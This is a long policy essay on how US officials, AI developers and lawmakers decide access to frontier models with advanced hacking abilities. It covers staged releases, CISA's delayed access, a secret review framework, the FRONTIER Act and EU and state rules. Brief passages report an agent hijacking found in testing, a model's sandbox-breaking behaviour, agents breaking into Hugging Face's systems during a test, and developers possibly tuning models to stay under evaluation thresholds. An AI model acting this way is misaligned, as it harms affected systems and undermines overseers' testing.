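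OpenAI became more restrictive with GPT-6 Astra. It announced on 1 September that only a small group of testers would get the model's advanced cybersecurity capabilities at first, followed by Daybreak Blue customers. In April it had argued that confining such systems to a very small number of approved partners missed the central challenge. Its plan had also included the principle that more powerful models need stronger vetting, so OpenAI did not exactly contradict itself. But once it had a model that it considered as dangerous as Anthropic considered Mythos, it also limited initial access to a small group.

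Two days later OpenAI committed $1 billion to help defenders with small budgets, such as water systems, community banks and local governments. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. As with Anthropic's credits, most of the help comes as the company's own product and support, so the commitment probably costs OpenAI less than $1 billion. The programme also includes a training pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which serves state and local bodies.

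Anthropic, by contrast, limited Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). tbreak (2026) reported that these partners were at first all US organisations and that Anthropic was coordinating with the government on adding others. The public received Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards.

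Anthropic widened access with Mythos 5.2 in November. Organisations could apply through the expanded Cyber Verification Program. Business customers outside the programme could use the model inside Claude Security, a product that scans code and tracks repairs, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A packaged scanner gives customers much of the defensive benefit with less freedom to build attacks. On 30 November, Anthropic let verified public-sector security teams apply to use the model in Amazon's cloud region for US government work. Approved customers can also run it there on data subject to arms-export rules.

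### Why CISA had to wait

CISA is the hardest case for supporters of developer choice. In the second half of April it did not have Mythos Preview, two sources told Axios. The NSA was using the model and CAISI was reportedly testing it, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Tech Brew compared CISA with the forum members in the headline of *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026). CISA waited roughly two months for full access. In mid-June a US official said the agency had received it about a week earlier, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

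Anthropic drew up the list, and CISA was not on it. But the company had briefed CISA on the model's abilities in early April, so it was not hiding the model from the agency. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic offered CISA access or refused a request for it. Both declined to comment to Axios.

There is more evidence of delay at the White House. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials negotiating wider access for civilian agencies in April, so CISA's access seems to have depended at least partly on talks above its level. The White House was also resisting the addition of new users that month, partly to protect service for existing government users. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon may have made officials wary, though it did not keep the model from the NSA, part of the Pentagon. When CISA finally had the model, the Office of the National Cyber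 Director (ONCD) had not given the agency clear parameters for using it, the official told Defense One.

CISA was poorly placed to argue its own case. It had lost more than a third of its workforce, and Nick Andersen, its acting director, told lawmakers in April that its resources were "more limited than I would like". An agency short of analysts may not push hard for a tool that produces thousands of reports to analyse. Axios said it was unclear what role the agency's turmoil played, and no later account has clarified this.

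CISA got access shortly after 2 June, when Anthropic expanded Glasswing and Trump signed his order. Either event could have led to this, so the timing doesn't show what had held up access. The White House seems the most likely cause of the delay, with the agency's weakness contributing, but that judgement rests on a few news reports with anonymous sources. To be more certain, we would need to know when CISA requested access, if it did, when Anthropic offered it, if it did, and whether anyone in the White House told either of them to wait.

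The reason for CISA's delayed access matters for the argument about speed. If the White House caused the delay, Anthropic supplied its partners in days while the government took two months to get the tool to its own cyber defence agency. If Anthropic chose to pass over CISA, its private list left out the agency whose job is to warn everyone else who was not on it.

### The dispute over selection criteria

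Defense One called the distribution of Mythos Preview "a non-public process". In June Anthropic gave its criterion of 100 million people and mentioned security requirements, but it did not name the 150 new organisations, explain how it made the estimate, or say what a rejected organisation could do.

Vaibhav Garg, who directs cybersecurity research at the internet provider Comcast, argued at a panel on 3 June that access decisions affect the public interest and that private companies should not make them alone. Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026) quotes him calling for "a public and transparent and well-coordinated process". He warned that without one, the companies might leave out parties that critical infrastructure depends on. The panellists broadly agreed that internal deliberation at AI companies was not enough for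 a problem of this size.

Garg compared the situation with the 1990s, when the security community worked out how to coordinate the disclosure of flaws. The comparison is useful because those customs grew up largely among researchers, software makers and a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon, without a statute. A developer could run a public process without officials choosing the users, by publishing its criteria, giving reasons when it refuses an applicant and letting someone outside the company hear appeals. It could fairly keep the full list of partners private, since attackers could use it to choose whose logins to steal, but that reason does not apply to the criteria.

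OpenAI responds that identity checks and objective rules already remove most of the arbitrariness in deciding who gets access. They do for the lower tiers, where anyone who meets the standard can get in, but they don't help at the top tier, where places are scarce and someone has to rank legitimate applicants. When OpenAI announced the small group of testers for Astra's advanced capabilities, it did not explain how it had chosen them.

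Anthropic has relied more on caution. "We are not confident that everybody should have access right now," it said in the spring, according to The Next Web. In September its head of public-sector business, Teresa Carlson, told a conference that some organisations were "not yet prepared to have the full capabilities" and recommended that they crawl before they walk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*. Garg would agree with part of this, since he told the same June panel that many organisations lack the means to run such a model, check its findings and patch at scale. But a developer can define readiness and publish the definition, so that applicants can work towards it.

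Daniel Castro, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the panel that adversaries would have this technology within months whatever the United States did. He estimated that China was three to six months behind. On that estimate, any list of approved organisations loses most of its protective value within half a year, and an organisation that spends those months appealing against a refusal loses the head start even if it wins. The Cyber Verification Program is Anthropic's most practical response to this problem so far, because organisations it did not invite in April can now apply, although Anthropic still decides who gets access.

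## The case for deciding jointly under voluntary rules

The Trump administration wants developers and officials to decide together who gets access, under rules that no company has to accept. Most of the large AI companies have cooperated, though OpenAI has publicly complained about how the arrangement worked in practice.

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended the approach on 1 October 2026, two days after Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls. He argued that once the government enters this field directly, it tends "to want to adjust the dials directly", which is difficult to reverse (Starks 2026, *National cyber director*). He thought direct government involvement would slow innovation while the United States has a significant lead over China. He also said coordination was improving, both between industry and government and within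 industry, and mentioned pilot projects on defence infrastructure and rural hospitals.

Voluntary rules are quicker to write. Trump gave officials 60 days to design a framework for reviewing new models, and the White House said they met the deadline. CISA's incident-reporting rule, by contrast, is still not in force after four years. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that would need no legislation. Developers would show the government any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. The institute warns that a regulatory choke point would become "a tool of political power" for later administrations.

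Supporters also argue that companies share more when they aren't ordered to. When the government tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 this summer, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington and kept them there to answer questions, according to Axios. A statute that requires a company to hand over a model can't easily require the company's engineers to be helpful. But compulsion may not end candour. Bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and bankers still discuss weaknesses with them, partly because the law keeps most of what examiners learn confidential.

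The older partnership between agencies and infrastructure owners is a weaker precedent than its supporters suggest, because AI developers have more to lose by cooperating. A bank that reports a malicious server to its information-sharing centre risks some embarrassment, but an AI developer that offers its model for review may lose weeks of sales while a rival releases first. Developers therefore need a stronger reason to cooperate.

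### Testing by agreement

Voluntary testing began well before Mythos. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI in 2025. Google, Microsoft and xAI made agreements of their own in May 2026. (By October the centre had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI; the older abbreviation serves for both.)

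The 2024 agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its staff test a model and tell the developer what they find. In 2025, for example, they found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. By combining these flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, they could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. This example strongly supports the cooperative approach, because the product was tested and repaired without anyone first having to establish a right to test it or an obligation to repair it.

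The public learns much less. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. The institute and its British counterpart published joint evaluations of two models in late 2024, but the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could soften the centre's findings, while others think it could give the centre more influence.

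CAISI can also test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. The Associated Press compares this testing to car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls and publish the results. Those researchers can buy a car from a dealer, but CAISI cannot buy an unreleased model, so the developer decides which version CAISI sees and when, and may continue training it afterwards. CAISI can test open models without an agreement, because their developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. It evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek this way in 2025, but only after their release.

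### Section 3 of the executive order

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which added a second process to these agreements (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). In section 3, he gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department.

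The benchmarks measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and a model that scores above a threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the final decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. It is not entirely clear from the wording whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called it a significant choice to have an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial AI.

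The framework has to let developers ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to select the trusted partners who will receive it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", who may get it well before the public does. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer a week. The draft that circulated in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

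Trump's instructions in section 3 of the order are all to federal officials. Under subsection (c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Some press reports have nonetheless made the process sound compulsory. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, wrote that the order "instructs" AI labs to submit their models within a 30-day limit, although she also described the process as voluntary.

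That subsection gives developers less protection than it seems to. Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute, so the subsection rules out something the order could not have done anyway. It also limits only section 3, leaving in place any powers officials have under other laws. Section 5 says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so neither a developer whose review ran past 30 days nor a water utility that the two sides left off their list of partners could rely on the order to sue.

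### An imagined model goes through the process

Suppose a developer has trained Heron, a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps to itself) that is very good at finding flaws in the controllers that run water pumps. The developer wants to give selected partners access to it on 1 March 2027 and to sell it to everyone from 1 April. The table follows the text of section 3, whose only time limit is the 30 days.

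| Date | Step | Who decides | If the developer declines | If the government objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The developer asks whether Heron is a covered frontier model | The developer | It can release Heron on its own schedule | Officials can ask it to take part |
| 12–29 January | Testers run the classified benchmarks on Heron | The NSA director, after consulting other officials | The agencies have no scores to judge by | The director can designate Heron over the developer's protests |
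| 30 January – 1 March | Agencies examine Heron | The developer grants access, and the agencies choose their tests | The agencies get no early look at Heron | They can ask for stronger safeguards or a delay |
| February | The two sides draw up a list of partners | Both | It picks its own partners | They have to negotiate, because section 3 has no tie-break |
| 1 March | Partners start using Heron | The developer | It can skip this stage | They can ask it to wait |
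| 1 April | Heron goes on general sale | The developer | It can keep Heron restricted | They can ask it to wait |

On paper, the designation is the only decision the government makes alone, and it does not oblige the developer to do anything.

The January step is the least clear. The 30-day period applies to models that are already covered, but someone has to test Heron first to find out whether it is covered. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes benchmarks that companies may use to assess their own models, so the developer might run them, though its staff would presumably need security clearances. If the agencies run them, they need access to Heron before the 30 days begin, so the whole review takes longer than 30 days.

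In February only the company and the agencies have the tool. The agencies might use it to find a serious flaw in a common pump controller. CISA would want to warn the maker at once, while the NSA might prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The interagency panel that handles such disputes would presumably have to decide. The order calls for requirements on how the government uses a model but leaves the details to the framework. The Congressional Research Service also warns that concentrating sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

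Suppose that on 25 February testers find an easy way round Heron's safeguards, tell the developer and ask it to wait a month. The developer could refuse without breaking any rule in section 3, but it would know that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline. Most of the government's bargaining power in the voluntary process comes from laws outside it.

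### GPT-5.6 as a trial run

The administration was reviewing a model in June, before it had written the framework. ONCD and the White House's science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. This was the first time the U.S. government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

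OpenAI complied on 26 June and gave the model to roughly 20 unnamed customers, according to Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The company said publicly only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The Information reported the memo, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, and also reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Altman to warn him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies.

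CAISI tested the model, and on 8 July the administration cleared it for wide release. OpenAI launched it the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

This was quick, and it kept a powerful model in a few hands while officials examined it. It was also the kind of direct intervention that Cairncross warned about in October, yet his office had helped make the request in June, without any legislation. A statute could at least have specified which officials had to agree and when they had to answer, which might have made Lutnick's call to Altman unnecessary.

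*OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*, in The Straits Times, reports that OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and asked for "a repeatable process for future model releases". Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Section 3, however, gives the government a role in picking the early customers. OpenAI can accept joint testing without accepting joint selection of customers, and the companies' public support has mostly been for testing.

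### The August framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete, and the next day staff briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. The administration did not plan to publish the document, and only participating companies would get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Industry had sent back edits on a draft, but at the August meeting officials did not let anyone keep, scan or photograph the final version, Axios reported in September.

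Outsiders know about the framework from people who were briefed on it. They told Axios that a covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but that the framework doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source described the definition as the government telling companies that they know a new frontier model when they are making one. A group of officials from different offices would conduct each review, and models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them.

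Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This partly fixes the problem that developers choose which version to show. But a developer that learns of a serious problem in a finished model has less time to fix it and more money to lose by delaying the launch.

Employees would have limited access to a model during its review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If she is right, the limit would be a substantial concession, because AI companies use unreleased models for their own research and programming.

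The framework reportedly has no process for companies to publicly disclose incidents caused by their unreleased models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and an unreleased model was partly responsible. A review in the last 30 days before release is too late to prevent such an accident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. The lack of a disclosure process is harder to excuse than the framework's vague definitions, because the break-in became public in July and officials finished the framework at the start of August.

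Government officials have reviewed at least one model since then, GPT-6 Astra, which Altman confirmed they had reviewed before its release in September. He said the process was not mandatory, "but we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, and he called it productive. OpenAI then released the model in stages, with paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers due to get it within days of the first organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

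It is hard to tell what the review contributed. OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical and slowed the release to run more safety tests, so it might have staged the release the same way without officials. Altman did not say how long the review took, what the testers found or whether they asked for changes. Even a one-page public summary would have given supporters of joint decisions their first real evidence that a review had changed something.

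### Licensing without a licence

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that was more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same charge. The paper recounts that ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for officials' approval before the general release. It adds that in August the administration settled the rules for future releases and kept them secret. The centre concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but says that together they do, because every developer has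 seen what happened to Anthropic.

Supporters can reply that OpenAI describes its restriction as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026), and that the export controls had their own legal basis and were not a punishment for declining a review. Anthropic had been working with the government to find security flaws in its Fable model before the release, and officials reportedly raised no objection when it told them of its plans.

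That last fact weakens the case for the joint approach more than it helps. A developer submits to review partly so that officials will raise their objections before customers depend on the model. Anthropic cooperated, heard no objections, and lost the model days after launch. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after the release and had no agreed threshold. A framework that officials followed would improve on this by giving developers an answer from one group of officials before launch.

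"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6. OpenAI needed the agreement of particular officials, who approved its customers one by one, and it had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing. The term applies less clearly to Astra, because outsiders don't know whether the government approved the release or only commented on it. The clearest test would be whether a developer could decline a review and release a covered model without retaliation. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is likely to try this, since both had filed confidentially by June to go public and would not want a fight with Washington just before their offerings.

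The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

### Secret rules and absent companies

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for enforceable federal rules on AI, objected to the secrecy of the framework, which it described as a rulebook for keeping the public safe. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," it wrote in a post that Nolan quotes. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling".

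The administration has a good reason to keep the benchmarks secret. Developers who knew the tests could train their models to score just under the threshold, and attackers would learn which capabilities worry the NSA most. But this does not justify hiding the procedure. Without revealing the tests, the administration could publish who conducts a review, how long each step takes, how it selects partners and whether a developer can contest a designation. It had published none of this by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos Preview in April.

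Secrecy also makes voluntary rules harder to enforce. The main penalty for a company that breaks one is public embarrassment, and the public can't notice a breach of terms it has never seen.

Companies outside the briefings have a more practical complaint. Semafor noted that they may have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. Developers with less advanced systems will probably stay outside the framework. Their absence makes sense if the purpose is to find dangerous capabilities, but smaller developers told Nolan they worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" models. A hospital's purchasing department might well treat a federal review as a mark of quality, even though the reviewers looked only at hacking.

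The exclusion of open models is odder. Some open-model developers may welcome it, because it spares them the delay. But a developer can switch off a closed model after release, as Anthropic did in June, while nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have downloaded it. So a review before release matters most for the models the framework excludes. The administration could reply that the leading Chinese developers of open models, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, would never submit to an NSA review, and that burdening only their American competitors would help the Chinese companies. This is a good argument against a mandatory review of open models, but the framework is voluntary, so inviting American developers to take part would not have burdened them.

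### Whether 30 days is long enough

Thirty days may be enough time to measure what a model can do, since the GPT-5.6 preview lasted less than half that, but it is too little time to fix the flaws the model finds. The customary disclosure deadlines of 45 and 90 days are longer, and six weeks into Project Glasswing, maintainers had patched only a small share of the serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Because the 30 days are for the government's own examination, most of the organisations that would have to make the repairs don't see the model until the period ends.

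A longer government review would be a poor remedy. A ninety-day review would take longer than the eight weeks between the general release of GPT-5.6 and the launch of Astra. A developer would have a strong reason to decline it, and if the developer accepted, officials might not finish their report on a model until after its successor was on sale.

It seems better to add the time after the review. Section 3 sets no minimum period between release to trusted partners and release to everyone else. Mythos Preview's partners had two months before Anthropic launched a successor, but GPT-5.6's had 13 days. The framework could set a minimum of 45 days for models above the threshold, or let the developer sell the model generally while withholding its most dangerous skills. OpenAI did the latter with Astra in September and will decide when that restriction ends.

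## The case for binding public authority

OpenAI will decide when to release Astra's most advanced hacking capabilities more widely, and its decision will affect people who have never bought anything from the company. Suppose a town's water utility depends on pump controllers from a small manufacturer that no developer has chosen as a partner. If attackers get a comparable model before the manufacturer has searched its own code for flaws, the town may lose its water. The residents have no contract with any developer, so they can't switch to a competitor, and nobody they elected chose the partners. Supporters of binding law want Congress to make a public body accountable for such choices, with published criteria and a right of appeal for rejected applicants.

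The United States has rationed protection in roughly this way before. In December 2020 an advisory committee to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention voted at a public meeting to recommend that health workers and nursing-home residents get the first Covid-19 vaccines. States could depart from the advice, but they had to defend their priorities to voters. Pfizer and Moderna knew their vaccines better than anyone, but few people thought this entitled them to choose who received them. The parallel is imperfect because the government had bought the doses. It would need a law to get a comparable say over who uses Mythos, which it has not bought.

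A developer could publish criteria and hear appeals without a law, but it could also stop doing so. OpenAI promised clear, objective criteria in April, but in September it gave a small group access to Astra's advanced capabilities without explaining how it had chosen them. A legal duty to publish criteria would have applied to the new model too. Appeals are harder to make useful, because the head start may be over before anyone rules. An agency could give a rejected applicant temporary access while it decides, or give an applicant who wins an appeal access to the next model.

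### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The main bill in Congress would leave most of these choices with developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts the Commerce Department in charge and creates an Under Secretary for AI Security to write and administer the rules. It covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For example, the model might carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or give someone help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available.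 An attack that closed one rural hospital for a week would probably fall below both thresholds.

The duties grow with the size of the developer, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
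| Large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report every three months on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Give a licensed verifier access to records, staff and systems; respond to its findings within set deadlines |

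*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that the strictest tier covers roughly five companies. The Commerce Department would license private organisations as their verifiers, and these would have to show their independence from the AI industry. A verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate and report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. Officials could demand the full report and the material behind it. The bill therefore gives the government information about a model, while the verifier gets access to the company's systems.

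A developer that broke the reporting or verification rules would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each further day would count as a new violation. The penalty for failing to register would be $10,000 a day, a small sum for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI. The US Attorney General could sue to collect the penalties, and so could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports.

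The bill's most important clause for staged access is an exemption that lets a developer delay publishing its report on a new model. The report normally has to include any general restrictions on the model's use. If the developer releases the model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, it can send the report to the Under Secretary and wait to publish it until the model is released without those obligations. A programme like Glasswing would probably qualify. Officials would know the terms of access from the start, but a hospital that wanted to apply would not, and the bill gives the hospital no right to reasons for a refusal or to an appeal.

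### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power, in Section 8, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to particular people, purposes or channels of access, so the Secretary could remove a user from a developer's access list, but the section would not let the Secretary add one.

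If the bill had become law, the Secretary could serve a provisional order stopping the developer of Heron, the imagined model that finds flaws in pump controllers, from releasing it to partners. An order served on 1 March 2027 would take effect at once, and the developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing. If it asked on the last day, the Secretary would have until 10 April to hold the hearing and rule, and would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April. A final order could replace it for 90 days, and the Secretary could renew that order repeatedly, with a new written finding each time. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

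The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. That would put it in a better position than Anthropic was in June 2026, when the company spent two weeks in talks to restore a model for some of its users. But no court could review a provisional order until a final order followed, except on constitutional claims, so a provisional order that stopped a launch for six weeks and then lapsed might never reach a judge.

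Some supporters of the bill think section 8 applies too late. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has championed licensed verifiers, wants the government to be able to press companies to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This criticism applies especially to software flaws, which maintainers and operators need weeks or months to repair. Americans for Responsible Innovation headlined its assessment *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

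### A civilian agency or the NSA

Under the June executive order, the NSA director decides which models are covered. Trahan objects to this arrangement. After the White House declined to publish its review framework in August, she told Nolan that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Her bill would require the Commerce Department to publish final orders, with redactions, and send every order to four congressional committees within three days.

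The main argument for the NSA is that its staff intercept foreign communications, so they may learn which flaws hostile governments are already exploiting and what tools those governments are trying to build. A civilian tester can establish that Heron breaks into a pump controller, but can't tell without classified intelligence whether foreign attackers could already do the same. The tester therefore can't tell whether withholding Heron would protect anyone. The NSA also had Mythos Preview weeks before CISA did, and it has experts who can use such a model.

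These are reasons to consult the NSA, but it doesn't have to be the one that decides. When a foreign company wants to buy a sensitive American business, a committee led by the Treasury reviews the deal, and the Director of National Intelligence gives the committee a classified assessment of the threat. A civilian department could similarly make decisions about AI models with the NSA's advice. It would also have less reason than the NSA to leave a newly found flaw unrepaired for use in spying.

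The FRONTIER Act has no such provision. The Secretary has to consult only the Under Secretary, a subordinate, before issuing an order. A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security shutdown powers and require it to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials before using them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

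Civilian control doesn't guarantee openness either. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and has stopped publishing its research, and the FRONTIER Act would exempt the verifiers' reports from freedom-of-information requests. Trahan's point about questioning is stronger. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats have signalled they will investigate the administration's decisions on chip exports. Many of those decisions came from the Commerce Department. Congress would find it harder to hold a public inquiry into an NSA ruling that rested on classified tests.

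### AI as a critical infrastructure sector

CISA is another civilian candidate. In an August 2026 report, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the government designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector and make CISA its lead agency (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The sector would include frontier models and their weights, data centres, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI to users. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, told Johnson that CISA already manages eight sectors and is used to problems that cut across departments.

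Presidents have drawn up the list of sectors by directive, so Trump could add one without a new law. Since 2021, a statute has set out the duties of each sector's lead agency, including assessing risks, sharing information and helping with incidents. Johnson reports that designation also brings services, often free, such as incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told Johnson that designation marks an industry as part of a function that the population and the economy depend on.

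Designation would not compel a developer to submit a model for testing, change its terms of access or admit a user. It might widen one duty, because CISA's incident-reporting rule, once in force, will apply to companies in designated sectors. But the largest AI developers may already count as part of the information technology sector. Mostly, designation would treat developers as possible victims of attack. That is sensible for companies whose model weights foreign spies would like to steal, but it would not help the town with the vulnerable pumps.

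Hayden predicted a turf war within the government over any formal lead for AI security, and pointed out that the space and cloud-computing industries have also asked to be designated as critical infrastructure. Johnson notes that the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken more prominent roles under Trump. When the Obama administration designated election systems as critical infrastructure in January 2017, state officials objected that federal control would follow. It did not, and many of the states later used CISA's free security scans. CISA would now have to take on the new sector with a much smaller workforce.

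### Binding rules in Europe and the states

The European Union already has the power to examine a model against its developer's wishes. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can ask a provider for documents, and if these don't settle whether the provider is complying, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk. In either case, it can demand access to the model through its programming interface, or to the source code.

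The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $365 million for a year-long violation of the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. But the EU's AI Act covers models that a provider places on the European market. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations at first, and a model released that way could well fall outside the Commission's reach during the weeks when access matters most. The Commission also has no role in choosing early users.

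American state laws give governments information about AI developers and their models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois passed its own frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft. The Illinois law relies on outside audits, so the state learns about a model from an auditor's examination. An audit is more reliable than a developer's own account, but an auditor who checks whether a company follows its safety plan may never test how well the model can break into a network.

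The FRONTIER Act could end these state duties before it replaced them. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. The section has no delayed start, while most of the federal duties would begin a year or more after enactment. If courts read "new" to include state laws already in force, developers would have fewer obligations than they have now until the federal duties began.

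The states have also met resistance from the White House. In February its intergovernmental affairs office called a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting senator in a June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote.

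### What OpenAI wants

In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on AI safety, having published a blueprint for a federal framework in June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, summarises the blueprint as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law and then pre-empt the states. The blueprint would also strengthen CAISI.

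OpenAI was therefore asking largely for duties it already had, or expected soon to have, under state law, but with one regulator instead of several. That is convenient for the company, but it would also apply the duties nationwide and give federal testers a firmer position. OpenAI's support for binding rules does not seem to include public control of access, since Sam Altman had complained in June about the government picking customers.

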